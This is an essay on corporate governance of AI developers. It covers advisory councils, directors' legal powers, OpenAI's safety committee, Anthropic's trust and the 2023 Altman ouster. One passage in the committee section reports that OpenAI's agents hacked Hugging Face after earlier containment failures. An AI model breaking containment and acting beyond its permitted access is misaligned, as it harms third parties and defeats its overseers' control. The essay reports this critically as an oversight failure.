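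The Financial Times, which broke the news of the shelving, gave more weight to investors and staff. Their objections were reportedly decisive, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. The investors had a recent example to worry about. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had faced bans and threats of legal action after its chatbot Grok produced undressed images of real people, including minors, according to TechSpot. Staff had already stopped similar ideas in 2024, when there was no council, so they may not have needed its help in 2026 either.

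The errors in age detection explain the delay better than they explain the indefinite hold. The 12 percent error rate for minors applied "at one point", according to the Journal's sources, and The Next Web gives roughly 10 percent for users in general. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof. The system estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by treating more adults as minors, or it could have asked for identity documents. Either option would have annoyed adults but given OpenAI a way to launch.

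The models themselves were a harder problem for the company. The Next Web reports that models trained on data that included sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which the engineers found hard to filter out. AI Dungeon had a similar problem five years earlier.

In the same week, OpenAI also announced the closure of its video app Sora, as part of a move away from what it called "side quests". The unfinished feature had many critics and a small expected return, so OpenAI might have dropped it that week even if the council had said nothing.

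OpenAI's stated reason, that it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachments, suggests that the council had some influence. If OpenAI had only wanted to save money, it wouldn't have needed to mention research, and if it had been worried only about minors, it would have promised a better age check. Emotional dependence was also one of the two dangers that the council had raised in January. However, OpenAI's staff had listed emotional overreliance in internal documents, so the company could have got the idea from them. Most likely, investors and staff stopped the project, and the council's warning, once public, made it easier for them to win the argument.

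### Axon's ethics board and Google's external council

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board published a report advising against face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology wasn't reliable enough. Axon publicly agreed not to sell the feature for the time being, though following the advice didn't mean giving up a product it already sold.

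In the spring of 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. On May 24, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools to stop mass shootings. This went well beyond the trial the board had just rejected. The board objected in public, and within days Axon paused the project and nine of the twelve members resigned. They said they had pleaded with the company before the announcement to pull back.

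Smith said that he had wanted to start a conversation about a possible solution to school shootings, and that Axon would now consult more widely. More board members resigned than had voted against the trial, so at least one who had been willing to let police test the drones also left. That member must have objected to the new plan or to how Axon had treated the board.

Axon later created a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the old board had advised against in 2019. Face recognition had improved since then, and Axon may have had good reasons to reconsider. But the old board no longer existed to examine those reasons, and its advice had never been binding.

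Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had held a meeting. The company said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, and it continued to review its AI projects internally.

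Google had some reason to want a conservative on the council, since its products serve people of all political views. But its employees would have had to act on the council's advice, and many of them objected to its membership from the start. OpenAI's council was in a stronger position because many employees there already shared its worries.

### What makes advice harder to ignore

Advice is easier to follow if the company asks for it early. Axon's board gave its view on face recognition before the company had a product to defend, so Axon could agree without embarrassment. Altman announced erotica before OpenAI's council gave its advice, and the company couldn't accept that advice without publicly reversing itself. A company could agree to consult its council before it announces any product in the council's field. This would delay an announcement by a few weeks at most, and executives could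 still overrule the advice.

A recorded vote helps too. Axon's board could tell the public its exact vote count, and the four votes in favour made it hard to dismiss the members as people who would oppose anything. OpenAI's council was more united, but no one has published a record of its position, so outsiders know it only through unnamed sources. A short written objection would also let directors read the council's position. OpenAI could agree to send the Safety and Security Committee any objection that most of the council supports.

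It also helps to follow a warning with a request for a numerical limit. On underage access, the members might have asked OpenAI for the highest error rate at which it would launch. If the company had given a figure in October, launching later with a worse rate would have been awkward. If it had refused, the members would have learned something about how firm its safeguards were.

Publication is the most difficult of these to arrange. A company can reject private advice without consequence, but it won't show much to advisers who can publish whenever they like. As a compromise, the council could give its advice in private and the company could answer in writing, with both documents made public when the product launches. The company could remove trade secrets but not criticism. OpenAI has already accepted a similar rule for Apollo's reports, so it can't easily call the idea unworkable.

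### Whether a council only lends the company respectability

A critic could reply that none of this matters without a veto, and that the company gets a list of distinguished names in exchange for some meetings. OpenAI's behaviour gives this objection some support. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) named the council among the experts helping with a new feature that would alert a person's trusted contact when that person might need support. The update did not mention adult mode, which the council had unanimously opposed the month before. Parents who relied on OpenAI's own posts would therefore have thought that the experts were broadly happy with the company.

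The experts did have some influence, however. The council helped to word the message sent to the parent of a distressed teenager, which matters a good deal to that family. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not supposed to use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits unnamed experts and developmental science, so it's unclear whether the council played a part. These are improvements to products that OpenAI wanted to release anyway, and a council can do a lot of good on such questions without a veto.

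A veto would also create problems. Knowing about mental health doesn't make the council's members the right people to decide how much freedom adults should have. They have no legal duty to the company or the public, and nobody elected them. A company that had to obey its advisers would probably choose more agreeable ones, or define their subject so narrowly that they could rarely use the veto.

Members do have their own reputations, which the company can't take from them. If a company wants a council for its respectability, the members can threaten to leave and explain why. Axon paused its drone project within days when its board objected in public and most of the members quit. But a mass resignation works only once, and Axon recruited new advisers afterwards. Resigning is also a poor way to influence the small decisions where a council is often most useful.

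An expert therefore has the most bargaining power before joining, while the company still wants to announce their name. That is the best time to ask for early consultation, a written answer to any objection and the right to publish a dissent. OpenAI's advisers could still ask for these terms, since adult mode is only on hold and the company may later want their support for it.

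## What directors can do: information, votes, vetoes and removal

Directors have a legal right to company information, which advisers have to bargain for. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies, so their directors start with much the same powers. A single director can demand documents, record a dissent or resign without anyone's permission. Halting a release or dismissing the chief executive takes other directors' votes, which a dissenter will rarely win without evidence.

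### Asking for documents

Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If management refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company must show that the purpose is improper. A director who must decide whether a model is safe to release has a proper reason to see its test results.

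A question from the board can slow a launch by itself, so most directors will never need to go to court. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had often "asked for more data prior to final review", and that this had ended up delaying models. Directors can make such a request without accusing anyone, so managers can comply without embarrassment.

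Knowing what to ask for is harder, because directors mostly see what management puts in the board papers. A director who had never heard of the agents' message board at OpenAI couldn't have requested the logs. A broad request helps, such as one for every serious safety alarm since the last meeting and the name of whoever decided to continue after each. A researcher may do more good by telling a director which document to ask for than by sending a long essay about risk.

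The right to information also has limits. In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), the Court of Chancery held that a company generally can't hide its lawyers' advice from a director. But the court said the other directors can openly form a special committee that excludes the dissenter, and can withhold legal advice once the dissenter has clearly become an opponent. A director who threatens to sue too early may therefore lose access to some of the most useful documents.

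### Putting an objection on record

A director who loses a vote can ask for the minutes to show the dissent and the reasons for it. Many American states presume that directors who attended a meeting agreed with its decisions unless they put their dissent on record. Delaware's statute addresses dissent only for a few matters, such as unlawful dividends, but a record of it is still good evidence of who knew what. Minutes tend to be brief, and someone who works for the company usually drafts them, so a director is safer handing in a short written statement, asking the secretary to attach it, and checking the draft before the board approves it.

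Delaware law also gives a lone dissenter a small power to delay. A board can act without meeting only if every director consents in writing, so one refusal forces the others to hold a meeting and hear the objection, though they can still outvote the dissenter.

Outside advice is more powerful because it counters the usual reply to a worried director, that the company's engineers understand the model better. The board or an authorised committee can hire an expert at the company's cost, while a single director may have to pay for one personally. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care. If the expert sides with the dissenter, the majority loses much of that protection. At OpenAI, the outside assessors might serve as these experts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists oversight and dispute resolution among the protocols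 for their work. Members of the Safety and Security Committee could ask them for a briefing without managers present.

### When a warning creates a legal risk for the board

Employees can't make a board act, but a written warning can make it legally risky for directors to do nothing. Directors have a duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Shareholders can then sue them on the company's behalf, but they must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. The judge in Caremark called this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

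Since 2019 Delaware's courts have let several of these claims go forward. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and its minutes showed no sign that the results had reached it. At Clovis Oncology, a drug company, the board received reports suggesting that managers were overstating how well a cancer drug worked, and the court found it plausible that the directors had ignored them. At Boeing, a judge allowed a claim over the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, and the directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

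If a warning is in the board papers, directors can't defend themselves by saying that nobody told them. When they can say that, shareholders have to attack the reporting system instead. The warning is also easy to find afterwards. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited shareholders investigating a possible claim to formal records, such as minutes and the materials a board received for its decisions. Those records should include a memo that the board considered before a vote, but they will usually exclude an email between two engineers.

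Courts are much more willing to blame directors for ignoring lawbreaking than for taking a business risk that went wrong. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors, including the claim that they had ignored warning signs in the mortgage market. A memo that only calls a model dangerous might look to a judge like a warning about business risk. If the company is breaking its own published safety framework, the memo should say so, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for that.

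Executives also have a reason to pass such a memo upwards. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to the people above them. A head of safety who keeps a grave warning from the board could be personally liable.

The letter that Korbak and colleagues wrote after OpenAI dismissed them is a warning of this kind. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, and argued that staff could no longer tell which conduct might get them fired. SSC members who read it can't later claim they weren't told that staff might be afraid to report problems. But the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders to sue its directors, so they have more reason to worry about the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities.

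### OpenAI's committee with a veto

Those two officials shaped the structure OpenAI has had since October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it through a special class of shares. The attorneys general secured 20 concessions in return for allowing the change. According to Not For Private Gain, the most important requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues.

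OpenAI's rule is stricter than the ordinary one for public benefit corporations, whose directors balance the public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. If a colleague argues that delaying a dangerous model would cost the company a billion dollars, a director of Anthropic has to weigh that cost, but a director of OpenAI can reply that the company's charter excludes it. The reply works only if the other directors agree that the matter concerns safety, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

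The SSC was much weaker when OpenAI created it in May 2024. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Altman would lead it with three other directors, and that it would make recommendations to the full board. Altman has since left the committee. It now belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair can't be a director of the company but can observe the company's board meetings. The agreements give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, in addition to its power to halt a release.

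Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses this power. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he told the court, adding that the committee had met no pushback. He spoke under oath and from first-hand knowledge, but he was describing his own committee at a trial where OpenAI was defending its conduct. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the judge didn't need to decide how well the SSC works to do so.

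Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because the delays were short and did the company little harm. We would learn more from a case in which managers badly wanted to launch, the committee said no, and the managers complied. Still, two formal requests and an unknown number of informal delays are more than any outside advisory council has publicly achieved at OpenAI.

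Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do the whole job. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff works on overseeing the company. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract governing this is secret. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That was an odd way to describe them, since the nonprofit is supposed to have the last word on safety, but he was answering a question about safety researchers and may not have meant to play down the committee's role.

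Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could test the contract by asking in writing for a technical assistant who reports only to them. If the company refused, they could report the refusal to the attorneys general, whose offices are supposed to meet OpenAI's leaders regularly. California's attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

The public record also doesn't show what the SSC knew before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. If managers told the committee about the earlier containment failures, it has to explain why testing resumed. If they didn't, the case starts to resemble Blue Bell, where people in the company had worrying results that didn't reach the board. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident, so its members may have to examine their own part in it. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose what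 it told the committee, and when, in the annual public report that the agreements require.

The overlap between the two boards raises another doubt. In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit has the formal power to dismiss every director of the company, but nine of its ten directors would be voting on their own seats. Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, each run a bank that is an OpenAI customer. Directors like these know what large businesses need from AI, but a decision to hold back a model could affect their own companies.

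The biggest change since then is the arrival of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he hoped to offer the SSC his expertise. OpenAI had promised to create, by late October, a second seat for someone who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and he seems to fill it. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, so managers will find it harder to satisfy him with vague answers about test results. However, he is another part-time member of the committee. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as still a senior adviser at the government's AI standards centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He and Kolter are still heavily outnumbered on the full board.

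### Voting to remove the chief executive

A board can normally dismiss its chief executive by a simple majority, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. How freely directors can cast that vote depends on who elected them and who can remove them.

Anthropic announced in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five, including Christiano, and the trustees choose their successors for one-year terms. The trust holds special shares that let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents these shares as the foundation of the design. Anthropic reasoned that a public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public's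 interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, so the trust is meant to be a shareholder with aims besides profit.

Before going public, Anthropic updated the details in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26. The trust's single share now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The co-founders jointly own a company that holds their voting majority, which decides the other three seats. Each founder has one vote on how to use that majority, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so Dario Amodei can't control it alone.

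The trustees can't dismiss Amodei. A spokesperson said so in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, written just after Altman's removal, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the new prospectus. But the four directors they elect could dismiss him if they voted together, so trustees who had lost confidence in Amodei would have to persuade those four or replace them. If one of the four sided with management, the vote would fail by four to three. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic.

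Shareholders can also override the trust. The 2023 design included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow with the trust's power. Anthropic defended this as a way to correct an experiment that might go wrong, which is reasonable, since a handful of trustees could make bad decisions too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would then decide the kind of dispute in which a safety dissenter most needs the trust. If they backed the trustees, the founders would probably lose. But many own shares that could lose value if the trust forced a delay, and they may feel loyal to the founders.

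There is little evidence of how the trust would behave in such a dispute, because its known uses are ordinary appointments. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records that the trust put Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, on the board. It also raises the concern that the trust's documents might leave it without real power. That concern looks weaker now that the trust elects a majority of the board, but no one has reported the trust removing a director or opposing the founders. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and doubts that it is an AI safety body. Some of its choices fit that description. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined as a trustee, Anthropic stressed his background in law and international affairs and said that the trust also advises the board and leadership.

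That advisory role may be useful to a director who has lost a vote, because the trustees already have a reason to listen. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They have experience of regulation and government, but neither is an AI researcher, so they may depend more on outside advice than the SSC does.

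Directors have less power where one founder controls the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds shares in Meta that carry extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the public listing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk. Directors of such a company can still inspect documents and record a dissent. They could even vote to dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder could then use shareholder votes to replace them. Their best hope is to persuade the founder, much as an adviser would.

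One argument for founders having this much control is that they can accept a costly delay without fearing a revolt by investors, but that helps only if they want the delay. For years Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's seven founders at least have to persuade one another, and they don't choose most of the board.

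### Resigning, and what a stock market listing changes

A director who has lost every vote can resign, but normally can't publish board papers to explain why. Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, which includes keeping its secrets even after they leave the board. The company has the same good reasons for secrecy with directors as with advisers, and board papers may also describe unfixed security holes.

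If the company's shares trade on a US exchange, though, securities law gives it four business days to disclose that a director has left, under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events to investors. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must briefly describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about the circumstances. It must also give the director a copy of its account and file any further letter the director writes in reply.

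Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in 2006 in protest at how the company was handling an investigation into leaks. The chair had hired investigators to find out which director was leaking to journalists, and some of them obtained private phone records by pretending to be other people. Hewlett-Packard told investors that Perkins had left but not why, reasoning that he had disagreed with the chair and not with the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2007 that the rule required the company to disclose his reasons. It imposed no fine, and by then Perkins had already made the matter public himself.

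The wording of a resignation letter can affect what the company must disclose. If a director cites personal reasons, perhaps to part on good terms, the company can report the departure in a single line. If the director instead writes "I disagree with the decision to release this model before the safety committee had finished its review", that should force disclosure without revealing technical secrets. A lawyer should read the letter before the director sends it, because a detail that seems harmless to the director might still be confidential.

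Anthropic has been subject to this rule since it began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The rule covers its seven directors but not the trustees, so a trustee could resign in protest without the company having to tell investors why. OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). If only its operating company lists, Kolter or Christiano could leave the SSC over a dangerous release without triggering the disclosure, because neither is a director of that company.

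Listing also makes it much easier for shareholders to take up a dissenter's cause in court. Shareholders who think a public benefit corporation has neglected its balancing duty normally need 2% of its shares to sue. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so the threshold fell from about $22 billion to $2 million, which many individual investors could meet. Shareholders would still struggle to win, because Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

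On the other hand, a listed company faces more pressure to keep releasing products. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. A director who proposes a long delay will face objections about those bills. The director can reply that Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that it might make decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", so investors can't easily complain that they weren't told.

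Anthropic's directors may also become harder to remove later. Once most of the founders have left, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Unless a company's charter says otherwise, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors on such a board only for cause, and voting against a release wouldn't normally count as cause. For now, the founders' votes could be enough to remove a dissenter from one of the three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

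At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors have the most influence over a listing before it happens. The company needs their written approval to create new shares that can vote for directors, and it would have to create such shares to give a founder the kind of control Zuckerberg has. The directors could refuse to approve any listing plan that doesn't preserve the SSC's power to halt a release. They could also ask the company to promise to publish the reasons if an SSC member resigns over a disagreement, which would close the gap in the disclosure rule.

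## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which is the most drastic step a board can take. The directors who wanted him gone seemed to be in a strong position, because they held four of the six votes on the nonprofit board that controlled the business, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. But within five days they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

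Early accounts relied heavily on unnamed sources, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman has since produced better evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the four directors, gave a deposition in October 2025, and he and others testified at the trial in spring 2026. They were under oath but not neutral. Sutskever told the court that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, and said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

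### What the directors objected to

The other three were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Their main complaint was that they couldn't oversee a company whose chief executive kept things from them. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Directors were also surprised that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Altman said he didn't benefit from the fund.

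"We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, Fortune (2026) reports. The directors' case depended on all the incidents together, and a complaint like this is hard to explain to outsiders because each incident looks too small to justify a dismissal.

Altman also objected to a paper that Toner published with two co-authors in October 2023. *Decoding Intentions* discussed how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It approved of Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, and suggested that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to cut corners. Altman told colleagues that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work,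 and later said that Altman had misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

Altman's objection had some merit. Directors normally take criticism to the board first, because regulators and competitors can use anything they publish. Sutskever agreed with Altman. In the testimony reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and recalled that at one point he had supported removing Helen Toner from the board. Because Sutskever was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, the quarrel over the paper now looks unlikely to have been a main cause of the dismissal, though some early accounts treated it as one.

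Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He hadn't thought it feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman, but several departures in 2023 changed the board's balance. After he discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, they asked him, probably through D'Angelo, for supporting screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair.

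Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had already tried dissenting privately. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that in September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about constant panic and shifting priorities and apparently shared it with Altman. She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. In his memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for her feedback.

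Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call the next day. The board then announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft's leaders learned of the dismissal just before the public did.

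OpenAI's executives wanted to know what Altman had done. At one meeting, Murati and others told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. The executives also argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply was defensible in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might have to let its company fail if the company became dangerous enough. But the directors hadn't shown anyone that OpenAI was close to that point, so the executives may have concluded that the board didn't care whether the company survived.

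Over the weekend the directors discussed both terms for Altman's return and a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. He didn't know who had made the first approach. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, a company lawyer meanwhile told Toner that the directors could be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI collapsed, which she took as an attempt at intimidation.

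On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. The board also gave a slightly fuller explanation for removing Altman, saying that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on something, apparently this statement.

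Microsoft then made it much easier for staff to leave. Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and the company offered jobs to their colleagues. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a subsidiary in 24 hours, and the company estimated that hiring Altman and his team could cost nearly $25 billion. Courthouse News reports that Nadella wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor or going to Google.

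On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed.

Many of the signatories also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy employees' shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The signatures are therefore a poor guide to what staff thought of the board's complaints, which most of them had never seen, though the letter may still have been sincere. Even the two people who had gathered the evidence against Altman signed it. Sutskever testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He denied having worried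 about losing his own shares.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, without a board seat for the time being, and the old board secured his agreement to an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

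### The WilmerHale review and the former directors' reply

At the time, many outsiders guessed that the board had been trying to stop a dangerous technology. Reports of a research breakthrough called Q* encouraged this idea, although Shear said that week that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The later investigation supported Shear's account. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that the board's short public statement had been accurate and that the dismissal was within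 its "broad discretion". However, it found that the board had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but very little conduct forces a board to dismiss a chief executive. The directors needed only good enough reasons to choose dismissal, and the published summary doesn't settle whether they had them. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

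Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024). They argued in The Economist that May that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves with so much money to be made. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required Altman's replacement, and that they had found him forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. Altman told the court in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

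The new directors' good experience with Altman is evidence, but he had a strong reason to be careful with a board that was investigating him. The two sides also meant different things by a safety concern. The old board thought it couldn't judge whether models were safe if it couldn't rely on what Altman told it. It doesn't seem to have thought that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

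*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review by an internal safety board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Musk's side would prove its facts. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, yet he said in his deposition that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

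### Why the dismissal failed

That admission points to a weakness in the case against Altman. Sutskever hadn't checked Murati's claims with several of the people they concerned, including the lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." The memo recommended people for the directors to speak to, but he didn't know whether they had done so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

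Murati, the directors' most important source, later confirmed under oath that Altman wasn't always candid with her. But she called her concerns "completely management related", and she had wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors had reasonable grounds to distrust Altman, but they hadn't tested much of the evidence.

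Weak evidence can't have caused the revolt directly, because staff and investors never saw it. It may have caused it indirectly, by making the directors less willing to publish details they might have to defend in court. A director in a similar position should speak to each witness before the vote and ask what they think the board should do. An outside lawyer could ask this during a routine evaluation of the chief executive, without revealing that anyone was considering dismissal.

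The board's silence did more obvious damage. Nadella said he never got a clear explanation and called the episode "amateur city", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, reportedly said he would leave if the board couldn't document its reasons for removing Altman. Without an explanation, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had rarely met.

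The directors had some reason to be guarded, because much of the memo consisted of private messages and publishing them would have exposed Murati as the source. But their complaints about the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund didn't depend on her, so they could have published a page about what they themselves knew alongside the announcement. A director who can't write a page that would persuade a sceptical employee should probably look for more evidence or choose a milder step than dismissal.

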